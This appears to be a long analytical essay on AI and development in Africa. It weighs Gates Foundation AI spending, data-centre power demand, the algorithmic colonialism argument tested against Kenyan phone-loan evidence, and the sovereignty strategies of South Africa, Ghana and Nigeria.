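So far the Gates Foundation can answer that its AI spending hasn't displaced anything important. Fortune's *One year after Bill Gates surprised* reports that the 2026 budget raised spending on vaccines, polio and women's health along with AI. According to AllMind, the foundation ended its work on digital financial services, which could matter to Africans who use mobile money, while moving some work into AI partnerships, but that doesn't show that one cut funded the other. The foundation could raise spending in all these areas at once because its total budget grew, and it doesn't plan another increase for five years.

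The Gates Foundation is putting 40% of the $1 billion for AI into health care, 40% into education, and 10% each into farming and digital foundations, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Africa Chief Dr. Basinga Urges Africa to Prioritise Practical Ai* (2026). An AI tool for nurses therefore competes mainly with other ways of improving health, such as buying more drugs, so "AI versus health" is the wrong way to describe the choice. Whether the tool is a worse use of the money depends on how well it works compared with the drugs.

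The Gates Foundation's own leaders accept much of the critics' case. Paulin Basinga, its Africa director, told a meeting in Nairobi in November 2026 that technology can't substitute for investment in basic services, and that "it is not every time you need to deploy AI". Suzman says that AI efficiencies can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. Meanwhile, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Bill Gates has pledged that "all of our work" will take full advantage of AI. The cuts by the United States and other governments are a much larger loss than anything AI projects may have displaced, and AI did not cause the cuts in any of these accounts. But donors who expect software to do the work of missing nurses may find it easier to cut again.

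Whether AI projects compete with basic services for money also depends on who funds them. The $700 million that Cassava and Nvidia are spending on chips doesn't take money from clinics, because neither company would have spent it on nurses. Projects do compete with public services when a state buys, subsidises or guarantees them. Awonusi (2026) reports in *The grid inside the grid* that talks over the $1 billion data centre Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya had stalled by May 2026 over requests for guaranteed payments for its capacity. Under such a guarantee, the state would have to pay for the capacity even if nobody used it, from the same budget that funds schools.

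Attention is harder to measure than money. Ndege reported that AI was a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026. Other subjects probably got less time, but a summit agenda can't show which ones, or whether the leaders would have acted on them.

### Whether data centres bring power to everyone else

One of the best replies comes from Okolo herself, who concedes that investments in power and networks made for AI could outlast the AI boom. She adds, however, that governments should make these investments regardless of AI.

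Schindler and colleagues explain how data centres could help bring electricity to more people. Banks hesitate to finance a power station without reliable customers, and scattered rural households buy too little. A data centre uses a lot of power all day and can sign a long contract, which makes the loan safer. The IMF team calls such a customer an "anchor tenant". Once the station and its lines exist, nearby towns can connect to them.

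Data centres can also take power away from other customers. An IMF team estimates that if sub-Saharan Africa hosted only 0.5% of the world's AI data centre capacity in 2035, those centres would need about 14 gigawatts, a tenth of the region's generating capacity in 2023. If new supply doesn't keep up, prices rise. Where the state holds prices down, its subsidy bill rises instead and can crowd out public investment. The team suggests that governments tie data centre permits to commitments to extend the grid.

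In South Africa, the data centre operator Teraco is building a 120-megawatt solar plant in the Free State to supply its sites in Johannesburg and Cape Town. The project adds clean power and reduces demand for coal, but its electricity still travels over the national network, which the country needs to expand. Awonusi warns that such deals can create private islands of reliable power inside a weak public system, and proposes judging them by whether the public has more power after the servers start than before.

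The IMF paper is careful and fairly sceptical, but its main example of a successful anchor tenant is the Microsoft and G42 campus in Kenya, which it describes as already drawing geothermal power. The campus had only been announced, and talks on it had stalled. For now, the power-line reply describes what good contracts could achieve, and the critics are right to ask for the contracts first.

### What has changed since Okolo wrote

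Some technical remarks in Okolo's August 2025 article are now dated. She was right to dismiss a speaker's prediction that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, would arrive by the end of 2025. But she also wrote that AI systems were "quite far from being generally intelligent", and models have since improved so much that few specialists would now say this as confidently.

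Her doubts about language have held up better. She called plans to build an LLM for every African language infeasible because there was too little text to train on. In October 2026, *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) still described the absence of African languages from LLMs as a major concern for the continent's policymakers.

Her point about incentives applies to excellent models as well as poor ones. A company gains from claiming that AI is the only way to fix a health system, and an excellent model is easier to oversell because its demonstrations are more impressive. Even with a better model, a health system still needs antibiotics and money to pay its nurses.

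Better models do weaken a different part of the critics' case. As tools improve, they can solve more of the problems that really come from a lack of expertise, and they will more often be worth their price. A district official who would have been right to choose the solar panels in 2025 may have a harder decision today, at least for clinics that already have power.

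## The case that AI repeats colonial extraction

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, makes a criticism that would still apply if AI worked as its sellers promise, which critics of hype mostly doubt. Even if a loan app predicted perfectly who would repay, she would ask who owns the app, whose data it uses and where the interest goes.

*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) likens corporate control of African life through imported digital systems to colonial rule. This is usually called algorithmic colonialism. Nyamnjoh and Timcke link to Birhane's paper when they describe the anti-colonial frame in Africa Is a Country. Other scholars still develop the argument, including Ndaka, Avila-Acosta and colleagues (2025) in *Data Flows and Colonial Regimes in Africa*.

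### Birhane's argument

Colonial governments took control of a society's economy and politics and reordered them for their own benefit. Birhane argues that large technology companies now seek similar power over how Africans communicate, borrow and get services, gained by controlling digital infrastructure rather than by military force. She admits that the line between companies and states is blurry.

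Birhane first argues that Western companies, including Facebook, Google, Uber and Netflix, control much of Africa's digital infrastructure. In 2016 Facebook said it was mapping where people live across most of Africa, using satellite images and software that recognises buildings, and presented the map as humanitarian help. Birhane objects that Facebook had made itself the authority on Africa's population, and compares this to conquest by declaration, in which a newcomer announces a claim and then acts as if everyone had accepted it. The map is a good example of a company acting without permission, but it is weaker evidence of profit because Birhane doesn't show that Facebook earned anything from it. Her list of companies is also uneven, since a country can do without Netflix much more easily than without Google.

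Birhane also argues that imported systems carry their makers' values and interests, so they may not suit their users. Her clearest example is mammography. In a 2019 comparison, Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond concluded that mammograms, which detect breast cancer early in rich countries, are not an effective way to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger, reach a doctor later and have fewer treatments available, so examination by hand works better for them. Birhane expects some imported AI health tools to fail for similar reasons. Her warning is sensible, but it has to be checked for each tool.

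Her third claim is that companies treat human behaviour as "raw material free for the taking", and that phrases such as "data mining" and "data-rich continent" hide the person behind each record. Lenders, for example, look at a phone owner's browsing history, likes and locations to decide whether to lend.

Finally, Birhane argues that imports crowd out local products. She quotes a claim that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses and that its developers are left to write add-ons for foreign packages. The figure comes from an archived web page by a group called Knowledge Commons Brasil, and Birhane doesn't say how it was calculated. Even if it is right, it doesn't show crowding out, because a country with few software companies would import most of its software whether or not imports were holding local firms back.

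Some of her examples don't fit a story about Western companies. Zimbabwe's government got its facial recognition technology from China, according to the headline of the article she cites. Kenya's biometric identity system, which she fears will shut out minorities who lack birth certificates, is a government project. Vumacam, whose cameras she criticises for flagging black manual workers in Johannesburg as suspicious, is a South African company.

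Birhane says she objects to a business model, not to AI itself or even to AI from the West. She praises a tool that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team built to spot disease in cassava plants. She wants legal protection for individual rights, and wants the people a system affects to help design it.

### How two related theories differ

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, argue more broadly that data colonialism happens everywhere. In *Data colonialism* (Couldry and Mejias, 2018), they define the term as the appropriation of data about human life for profit, which they see as a continuation of historical colonialism. They argue that companies arrange daily life to produce a steady stream of data, then claim it as their own, much as colonisers claimed land. On this view, a teenager in Manchester whose phone records her movements is subject to data colonialism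 just as a trader in Kampala is. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019), they ask what laws might regulate this order and describe such laws as a way to make its injustices "liveable".

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford use the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They sort the harms of AI into algorithmic oppression, such as biased policing software; algorithmic exploitation, such as badly paid data labelling; and algorithmic dispossession, in which a few countries and firms write the rules for everyone.

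One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools on the 2015 Nigerian and 2017 Kenyan elections before using them in the United States and Britain, partly because Nigeria and Kenya had weaker data protection laws. That order fits Nigeria better than Kenya, which voted nine months after the firm had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. They also cite cases in rich countries, such as software for predicting child abuse that New Zealand's government first aimed at Māori families.

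| | Who holds the power | Who is subject to it | Why it counts as colonial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane | Western technology monopolies | Africans, above all the poor and minorities | Distant companies dominate and profit, as colonial powers did |
| Couldry and Mejias | Any company that captures data at scale | Everyone whose life becomes data | Companies appropriate data as colonisers appropriated land |
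| Mohamed and colleagues | States and firms at the old and new centres of power | Formerly colonised peoples, including minorities in rich countries | Colonial hierarchies persist and shape AI |

Birhane's remedy is for Africans to build for their own communities, while Mohamed and colleagues mostly address AI researchers, asking them to question their assumptions and learn from the communities they work with.

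Because of these differences, the same evidence can support one argument and weaken another. If British users also give up their data for nothing, that supports Couldry and Mejias but weakens Birhane's reason for singling out Africa. An African company that exploits African users is a bigger problem for her argument than for the others.

### Phone loans in Kenya

Birhane's most detailed example is mobile phone lending, and economists have measured its effects. Kenyans apply through an app or by dialling a short code that works on a basic phone, and the money often arrives on the phone within minutes. Lenders usually have no payslip or property to go on, so they score applicants using other records, such as calls, mobile money transactions or the contents of a smartphone. M-Shwari, which the phone company Safaricom runs with the Kenyan bank NCBA, charges 7.5% for a loan of up to 30 days, or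 90% a year for someone who keeps borrowing.

Birhane argues that microlenders profit from keeping poor people permanently in debt, while optimists say microloans lift people out of poverty by letting them start small businesses. She quotes the economist Milford Bateman, who writes that the microcredit industry in Africa exists only to extract value from the poorest communities.

Neither account fits the findings of the best study, *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019). It compared M-Shwari customers whose credit scores just qualified them for a loan with customers who had just missed the cut-off. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike, so any later difference probably came from access to the loan. About 34% of those eligible borrowed, and the loans added to their other credit instead of replacing it. Households with access were 6.3 percentage points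 less likely to cut spending after a setback such as an illness or a lost job.

That benefit is real but modest. In the study, 89% of people had suffered a setback in the previous six months, and 68% of those had cut their spending, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. At least 60% of people with access to a loan still had to cut back. Eligible households spent more on education but did not save more or own more productive assets, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks*. Suri said in a later lecture that the loans had no effect on total consumption or employment. The comparison covers only people near the cut-off, so it can't show what happens to heavy borrowers.

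M-Shwari is also a bank product. *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses national surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2024 to compare users of several phone-based services with similar non-users. People who borrowed through apps were less likely to have emergency savings and could not last as long without income. People with bank loans by phone did somewhat better than non-users, mainly in planning and in raising money for emergencies. People who saved through mobile banking did best, and were 14 percentage points more likely than non-users to have emergency savings and 4 points less likely to go short of food.

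These are associations, and people may turn to an app because they are already in trouble. Still, *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies*, a review of research from several countries, found little evidence that digital loans consistently improve borrowers' welfare, and found that customers often don't understand the terms.

### Debt, default and ownership

Many borrowers struggle to repay these loans. *Kenya's Digital Credit Revolution Five Years On*, by CGAP, a research group that works on finance for poor people, reports a survey in which about half of digital borrowers had paid late at least once and 13% admitted defaulting. The survey also found that 20% had bought less food so they could repay.

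The official figures look far worse. In June 2025, 83.1% of the lending in loans of 1,000 shillings (about $8) or less was non-performing, meaning long overdue, according to Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans*. It doesn't follow that eight in ten borrowers failed to repay, as the article concludes, because repaid loans leave the lender's books within weeks, while unpaid ones stay until the lender writes them off.

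If a lender makes 100 one-month loans every month, ten of each month's borrowers never repay, and it keeps each bad loan on its books for a year, it will have 100 current loans and 120 bad ones. About 55% of its loans will then be non-performing, even though 90% of borrowers paid. On the same assumptions, a non-performing rate of 83% would mean that about 41 borrowers in 100 default, which is still a terrible record but about half what the headline figure implies.

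Kenya's licensed digital lenders had 110.1 billion shillings outstanding in 6.74 million active accounts at the end of 2025, according to Capital FM's *CBK* (2026). By June 2026 the total was 153.8 billion shillings ($1.18 billion), double the figure a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Some of this growth may come from older lenders that entered the statistics only when they got a licence. The average loan is about $125, and more people are borrowing for food and school fees, according to Business Daily's *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341*. Borrowing for food supports Birhane's doubts that microcredit builds businesses, but it would also be expected if the loans mainly help people through bad months.

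Ownership is more mixed than Birhane suggests. She is right that Branch and Tala, two of the best-known loan apps in Kenya, have their headquarters in California. But when she wrote, her other example, Safaricom, was 40% owned by the British company Vodafone and 35% by the Kenyan government. Other investors, whom she describes as mainly wealthy foreigners, held the rest. She cites Safaricom's 2019 profit of $620 million, which went to shareholders. If it paid out all of that, the Kenyan state would have received $217 million. Most of the profit came from calls, data and money transfers, which have little to do with lending.

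Kenyan banks lend heavily by phone too. KCB, one of the largest, lends an average of 1.5 billion shillings (about $11.5 million) a day this way, Amadala (2026) reports. WeeTracker's *Kenya's Digital Lending Startups Lose Ground To Top Telco's Credit Push* (2024) reports that by early 2024 Safaricom's overdraft service, Fuliza, had pushed competitors out of the smallest loans. In 2026 the central bank cleared Nedbank, a South African bank, to buy 66% of NCBA, M-Shwari's bank. If the sale goes through, most of NCBA's share of the profit will go abroad, though to Johannesburg rather than California or London.

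### How well the colonial comparison fits

The comparison with colonialism is weakest on force. Britain ruled Kenya with soldiers and taxed African households partly to push them into working for wages on settlers' farms, which no lender can do. Birhane concedes this and says companies work through "invisible and nuanced mechanisms". Some pressure remains, because debt collectors in Kenya can be aggressive, and a state that buys surveillance cameras has police who can act on the footage.

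AI companies also do not rule territory as colonial powers did. Kenya's parliament passed a law in 2021 that let the central bank license digital lenders. *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reports that the bank has since received more than 800 applications and checks each firm's business model and directors. It had licensed only 281 lenders by October 2026, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). Kenya's regulators may be slow, but they answer to Kenyans and can make firms apply for permission to operate, which a colony could not do to its rulers.

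Nobody asked Africans to consent to Facebook's map, whereas borrowers apply for loans and accept the terms. But accepting terms means little if the lender hides them. Kenya's competition authority is investigating several lenders after complaints about high interest, undisclosed conditions and loans in other currencies, according to Business Daily's *CAK probes digital lenders over high fees, opaque loan terms*. Someone who urgently needs money for hospital care also has little chance to compare lenders.

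Profit and dependence fit the colonial comparison much better. Owners abroad earn money from poor Africans, and many African organisations rely on foreign models and cloud services that they could not easily replace. But both are true of much ordinary trade. When a Dutch hospital pays Microsoft for software, the profit leaves the Netherlands and the hospital would struggle to switch, but few people would call that colonialism. To show that this is more than ordinary trade, Birhane needs evidence that the terms are unusually bad, or that Africans have unusually little power to change them. Data also differs from land or copper because a company can copy it without using it up.

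Critics who call the AI industry colonial, rather than just unfair, argue that Africans are already part of it, as data labellers, miners and customers, on worse terms than others. Optimists tend to treat Africa as late to AI and expect it to catch up once it is ready. If the critics are right, faster adoption will not close the gap, because the same companies will keep most of the gains.

### Objections and replies

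Many people respond that Africans choose these services. Millions of Kenyans borrow by phone, and many come back, which suggests that the loans do them some good. The M-Shwari study supports this. Birhane could reply that people in an emergency will accept almost any terms, and that borrowers can't weigh a price they haven't understood. Both points are fair. Borrowers' choices are good evidence that they expect to gain, but not that the price is reasonable. This counts against Bateman's claim but doesn't answer Birhane's complaint about the business model.

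Another objection is that African firms and governments make their own choices. Safaricom, NCBA and KCB designed and sold loans, Kenya's government pursued biometric identity cards, and Zimbabwe's sought to buy facial recognition technology. Mohamed and colleagues report that South Africa, India and Indonesia refused to sign a declaration on international data flows in 2019 because they felt it ignored their interests. A defender of the analogy can reply that colonial governments also relied on local chiefs and tax collectors. They did, but if foreign ownership is taken as evidence of colonialism and local ownership as evidence of collaboration with it, no fact about ownership could count against the analogy.

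The hardest objection to answer is that being excluded from the AI boom may be worse than being included on unequal terms. The economist Joan Robinson argued more generally that being exploited is bad, but having nobody willing to exploit you can be worse. Most people in Chad have no electricity, and they are no better off because AI companies extract little from them.

M-Shwari's lending cut-off in Kenya allows a rare comparison between similar people who could and could not borrow. Those who could not borrow coped worse with setbacks, even though borrowers paid a 7.5% fee. For loan apps, however, survey evidence suggests that some borrowers might have been better off without them. The objection that exclusion is worse therefore holds for some products but not others.

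The objection also assumes that the only choice is between bad terms and nothing. A deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair, as when a shopkeeper doubles the price of water during a drought. Kenya licensed lenders instead of banning them or leaving them alone, and it could also encourage the savings accounts that seem to help people most. The objection is strongest where a country has little bargaining power and the company might really leave, which is more likely in Malawi or Chad than in Kenya or Nigeria.

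Phone loans also support Nyamnjoh and Timcke's point that the anti-colonial frame can hide differences among Africans. In Kenya, a Safaricom shareholder earns dividends from the same fees that a market trader struggles to pay. Women are less likely than men to own a phone or use digital credit, Kirui and colleagues note, and the loans suit casual labourers and small farmers badly because their income is irregular. Mohamed and colleagues similarly warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest".

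Birhane avoids part of this mistake, since many of the victims she describes are minorities whom their own governments or neighbours mistreat. But her conclusion contrasts local communities with distant Western companies, which makes it hard to account for a Kenyan bank that overcharges Kenyans. Couldry and Mejias handle that case more easily because their theory doesn't depend on where the owner lives, but that also means they say less about what is particular to Africa.

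### What the argument needs to be true

Two people can agree on every fact about phone loans and still disagree about whether the word "colonial" applies, so the analogy can't settle the matter. But the argument also includes factual claims that could prove false.

- Most of the profit from AI used in Africa goes to owners elsewhere, and African states recover little of it in tax. Contracts that leave large shares with local firms or governments would count against this.
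- The people who supply data and labour, including the workers who label it, get little in return and have little say. It matters whether they could refuse, and whether anyone paid or asked them.
- Imported systems work worse for Africans than for the people their makers had in mind, or do harm that nobody fixes. Good results from trials in African clinics and schools would weaken this claim, even if the tools came from California.
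- Foreign products hold back local ones that would otherwise have grown. This is the claim with the least evidence so far, since Birhane's 90% figure can't support it.
- African governments and organisations can't change the terms or leave. Kenya's licensing rules show that a government can set terms for lenders, some of them foreign. It might find this much harder with a company that supplies the model or the cloud service its own ministries run on.

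## The case for African ownership and control of AI

In October 2026 Ghana's communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, described his own government's reliance on foreign AI. *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026) reports that analysts in ministers' offices were putting memos and classified material into the American chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Ghana's data residency law aims to keep data in the country, but George called it "useless" if the government itself uses a foreign model.

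Supporters of digital sovereignty argue that the owner of an AI system sets the terms and keeps the profit, and that the owner's government can restrict who gets it, as the United States did with sales of advanced chips to China. Africans who only rent AI would therefore benefit only as long as it suits the owners and their governments, so supporters want African states, firms and communities to own the most important parts, or at least write the rules for them. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that Africans have good cause to put sovereignty first because colonial states and then foreign technology companies have undermined it for so long.

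Owning AI and regulating it are separate policies with very different costs. South Africa has mostly chosen regulation, while Ghana is trying to buy computing hardware.

### What to control, and who should control it

A country can control one part of AI and depend on others for the rest. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses a framework of data, compute, models and norms (the standards and safety rules that AI must meet). In each, a country can have anything from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign suppliers. Ghana, for example, could keep its data at home but process it on American chips with a model from Meta.

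Politicians also use the word "sovereignty" for different things. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) borrows four meanings from political theory. A state may want to regulate what crosses its borders, exercise real authority inside them, keep outsiders from making its decisions, or win recognition from other states. George seems to want all four. At a UNESCO forum in Riyadh in September 2026 he asked for a greater African presence in AI systems, according to *Land, learning and compute* (AIthropology Lab, 2026), and at home he wants government data kept off foreign chatbots. A data centre may help a state exercise authority inside its borders but do little to help it regulate what crosses them.

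It also matters which Africans are in control. A state can pass laws, tax and spend public money, so it can act on a larger scale than anyone else in the country. An African company such as Lelapa or Cassava may move faster, but it answers to its investors, some of whom may be foreign.

Communities have the least money and often the most at stake. Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed ownership, control, access and possession of their data since 1998, in opposition to their own federal government. An African language group could come into similar conflict with its national government. *HausaNLP* (2025) shows that community control can be cheap. It describes an open, community-run catalogue of datasets, tools and research on Hausa, a major language that still has too little freely available text. But foreign companies can use an open catalogue too, so some groups now write licences that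 limit who may profit from their data.

### South Africa's choice of rules

South Africa's *Draft national policy on data and cloud* (Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, 2021) named the country's data sovereignty as an aim. The department's final *National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024) keeps the term but takes a cautious approach to what the state should own. Officials considered building government data centres but decided the state probably couldn't afford to. They feared the buildings would become "white elephants" within a few years and the state would lose skilled staff to private firms.

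One reason is that the standards require a data centre serving the government to be available 99.995% of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. This is hard to meet in a country with a history of electricity shortages.

South Africa's State Information Technology Agency (SITA) will buy cloud services from industry on behalf of the government. Departments must consider cloud services first when they buy new technology. Data related to national security and sovereignty must stay on infrastructure inside the country, and anyone who processes data collected in South Africa must follow South African law.

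The security rule covers where the data is stored but not who owns the facility, so an American company's data centre in Johannesburg could meet it. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. *Sovereign AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between data localisation, which fixes the place of storage, and data sovereignty, which also requires control of the technology.

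The department admits that multinational companies dominate the South African market because of their size. Its remedies are studies by the Competition Commission and a duty on cloud providers to explain, before a customer signs, what it will cost to move data to a competitor. This duty matters because a customer who can leave has some power over a supplier it doesn't own. Much depends on SITA, which must write and enforce the contracts, and the department wants SITA to have more money and capacity for the job.

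### Ghana's choice of machines

On 31 March 2026 George said that Ghana's cabinet had approved $250 million for a national AI computing centre. President John Mahama confirmed the plan on 24 April, along with another $20 million for the national AI strategy, and compared data, computing power, connectivity and energy to the roads, ports and power plants of earlier eras, according to the Information Services Department's *Gov't to Invest $250 Million in World-Class AI Computing Centre*.

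Tech Labari's *Ghana Announced a $250 Million AI Compute Center* (2026) pointed out that the government had published no funding breakdown, technical specifications or timetable, and that Ghana had recently needed an IMF bailout. George has since said in *Phase I of Ghana's AI data centre to be completed* (2026) that phase one should be ready in 24 months, or around October 2028. It would give computing power to researchers, universities and businesses that now buy it abroad. He called the idea that it would meet all of Ghana's AI needs by then "wishful thinking". Fantevi's *Ghana Begins Work on National AI Computing Centre* (2026) reports that he said on 2 November that work had begun, although the government was still going through procurement twelve days earlier.

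Ghana's 2027 budget set aside $300 million over two years for both the AI centre and an upgrade of rural phone networks from 2G to 4G, according to B&FT's *Africa is building its digital backbone* (2026). If the centre still costs $250 million and the budget pays for all of it, only $50 million will remain for the rural networks. That would be a poor split for farmers who want weather forecasts and market prices, which the finance minister gave as reasons for the upgrade (*2027 Budget*, 2026).

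Ghana has two other computing projects on very different terms. In one, the United Arab Emirates will finance and oversee a $1 billion technology hub on land that Ghana provides, according to African Business' *Ghana and UAE sign $1bn deal* (2025). The Africa Climate Collaborative's *Commissioning of the upgraded High-Performance Computing (HPC) system* (2026) describes the other, an upgrade of a research computer at the University of Ghana.

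| Project | Announced cost | Who pays | Who runs or oversees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI centre | $250 million | Ghana's government | Ghana's government | Phase one due around October 2028 |
| Ningo-Prampram hub | $1 billion | United Arab Emirates | The UAE's Ports, Customs and Free Zone Corporation | Construction due to start in 2026 |
| University research computer | $500,000 (upgrade) | Africa Climate Collaborative, at the university | University of Ghana | In service since July 2026 |

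The $250 million would pay for 500 upgrades like the university's. Small machines can't do all the work of a large one, but Ghana doesn't yet know how many of its researchers need a large one, so the comparison is still useful. The UAE hub is the biggest project and gives Ghana the least control, because Ghana contributes only land and a policy framework.

Even the national centre may rely on a foreign builder. The Chinese company Huawei has expressed interest in it and agreed to provide free AI training for girls in return for business in Ghana, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations. Huawei has already built an e-government platform for Ghana, for which a Chinese state bank lent the country $30 million in 2006 at 2% interest over 20 years, according to AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending. The loan was cheap, but it ran until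 September 2026, much longer than most computer equipment lasts.

### National models or adapted ones

George also wants a national language model, which he calls "Ghana Chat", so that officials can use AI without sending documents abroad. He admits that it will be worse than ChatGPT and Claude at first, and expects it to improve as people use it. For that to happen, someone has to collect the conversations, check them and retrain the model on them. If those conversations contain classified memos, a later version could reveal one ministry's secrets to another, which is close to the problem Ghana Chat is meant to solve.

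Nigeria took a cheaper route. Its communications ministry, its national AI centre and the Nigerian company Awarri built N-ATLaS by adapting the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta lets anyone download. According to the model's documentation, cited in *NaijaFacts* (2026), the team trained it further on about 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. If an example averages 300 words, that is 180 million words. Meta trained the original Llama 3 on tens of thousands of times more text. The computing for such an adaptation costs little, so most of the effort goes into writing or collecting good examples.

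Adapting a model gives Nigeria more control than renting one. Nigeria can run N-ATLaS on its own machines, and Meta can't switch off a copy that Nigeria has already downloaded. But Meta decided what went into the original training and will decide whether to release the next version. A model may also write good Hausa but know little about Nigeria, so *NaijaFacts* tries to separate knowledge of a language from knowledge of the country.

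Those who want to train national models from scratch argue that adapting existing models cannot fix some problems. Yew and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-4 called the ownership of the Dokdo islands disputed between South Korea and Japan. South Korea's government rejects that description, and the episode encouraged Korean work on national models. Better performance in local languages is a stronger argument. Yew and colleagues also cite SEA-LION, a model from Singapore's government that is said to surpass leading corporate models in Indonesian languages. Lelapa trained its much smaller InkubaLM from scratch and reported in 2024 that it beat many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative, a narrow but useful task.

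*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for small specialised models that run on local computers or phones, rather than ever larger ones. It gives the hypothetical example of a model for a farmer in rural Kenya, trained on information about local soils, crops and weather. A community could own such a model outright, and could use it without a constant data connection, which matters where data is expensive. The farmer would still need a phone with enough memory, and somebody would have to collect accurate information on the soils, which may be harder than training the model.

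For Ghana's secret memos, running an adapted open model on government servers looks like the best choice, because it protects the documents and costs far less than training a new model. Training from scratch makes more sense where open models handle a language too badly for adaptation to help.

### Whether control is real when the chips are foreign

In Africa Is a Country, Nyamnjoh and Timcke doubt that a state controls the systems it rents, and add that it may also depend on consultants and on contracts that few people can inspect. The evidence on investment supports their doubt. In *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026) examined 46 projects announced in Africa from 2019 to 2025, worth $12.7 billion. Global data centre operators, large technology firms and development lenders dominated the spending. Physical infrastructure and capital took 73%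 of the money, while a few global firms kept control of the computing. Hung and colleagues conclude that a country needs infrastructure on its soil to govern AI, but that this isn't enough.

Companies also sell sovereignty as a product. Yew and colleagues list "sovereign" clouds, language models and "AI factories", Nvidia's name for data centres full of its chips. They compare these sales to the agreements that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East in the 20th century. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies bought a resource from host countries, whereas AI companies claim to supply one. They worry that buyers who let the seller define sovereignty may not gain the power the label implies.

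A country's control over AI is better measured by how badly it would suffer if a supplier left than by whether it is completely independent. *Sovereign AI* counts ownership of chip factories as part of true sovereignty, but even the United States relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips. The paper also warns that banning foreign cloud companies can hurt smaller economies. A government that has its own copy of an open model, staff who can run it, and a contract that lets it move its data is in a much better position than one with only a subscription, even if both use Nvidia chips.

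On that measure, a Huawei-built centre would only partly improve Ghana's position. Machines that Ghana owns would keep running after a dispute with Huawei, at least until they needed parts or updates. But Ghana would depend less on American cloud providers and more on a Chinese supplier.

### Whether any African budget can pay

Training a leading model costs more than $100 million, according to *An Alternative Trajectory*, and is forecast to cost a billion dollars in 2027. Ghana's whole centre would cost a quarter of that. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) finds that most African governments put no significant share of their budgets into AI innovation, apart from cases such as a South African research challenge. Private money doesn't fill the gap. Investors have put about $1.25 billion into African AI start-ups since 2019, compared with more than $100 billion a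 year worldwide.

This objection is decisive against building an African rival to ChatGPT, but most sovereignty advocates don't need one to achieve their goals. Translating a clinic's instructions into Twi or sorting a ministry's letters doesn't require the world's best model, and models of any given ability keep getting cheaper. Countries can also share costs. Singapore and Rwanda developed a guide to AI, presented at the United Nations in 2024, that advises small states to pool their demand and talent through coalitions.

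Falling prices weaken the case for ownership. If a good model costs almost nothing to rent, a country saves little by owning one, and the chips it buys in 2027 may look expensive by 2030. Ownership is easier to justify for sensitive data and neglected languages than for ordinary office work, which a university or a small business can do on whichever service is cheapest.

### Whether the state will share the gains

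Sovereignty advocates often overlook differences between what the state wants and what the public wants. Segun and colleagues support African control, but they also record activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and Uganda. A government that owns a national model can train it in Yoruba, and it can just as easily train it to repeat the official version of history.

Foreign firms have sold surveillance systems to African governments for years, so advocates can answer that repression doesn't require local ownership. But local ownership can still remove a check on government power. Nigeria's government once sought access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts. A company abroad can refuse such a request more easily than an agency whose budget the government controls.

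Local firms can also keep the gains for themselves. M-Shwari's phone loans were not cheap, even though Kenyan firms offered them.

The case for African control is stronger when advocates divide control instead of giving it all to a ministry. South Africa's policy assigns its data protection authorities to investigate breaches and assess both government agencies and companies, though it also notes a shortage of staff and money for enforcement. Community ownership divides control further, but a volunteer group can't run a $250 million centre.

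### What would show that ownership changes who benefits

The new building for Ghana's centre doesn't show that anyone outside the government has gained. It would help to know what a university pays for an hour of computing there compared with a foreign cloud, how many hours the machines stand idle, and which organisations use the rest. If ministries and a few firms in Accra use most of the hours, the centre will have moved some control to Ghana without spreading the benefit very far.

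Yew and colleagues recommend measuring technology transfer, or how much know-how the buyer has gained. Ghana could check whether its own engineers can repair and run the centre without the supplier. Nigeria could ask N-ATLaS and the leading foreign chatbots the same questions in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, then compare the quality and price of their answers. If a foreign chatbot does much better, N-ATLaS would still have some value as a private system for government documents, but less as a service for the public.

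The most demanding test of local ownership would compare two similar services, such as two loan apps or two clinic tools, one owned locally and one abroad, with customers in similar circumstances. If the local owner charged less, paid more tax at home or corrected mistakes faster, local ownership would be bringing the benefits its supporters expect. If the two owners behaved alike, licensing and competition rules would be a cheaper way to get the same benefits.

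## Do AI tools improve health, schooling and incomes in Africa?

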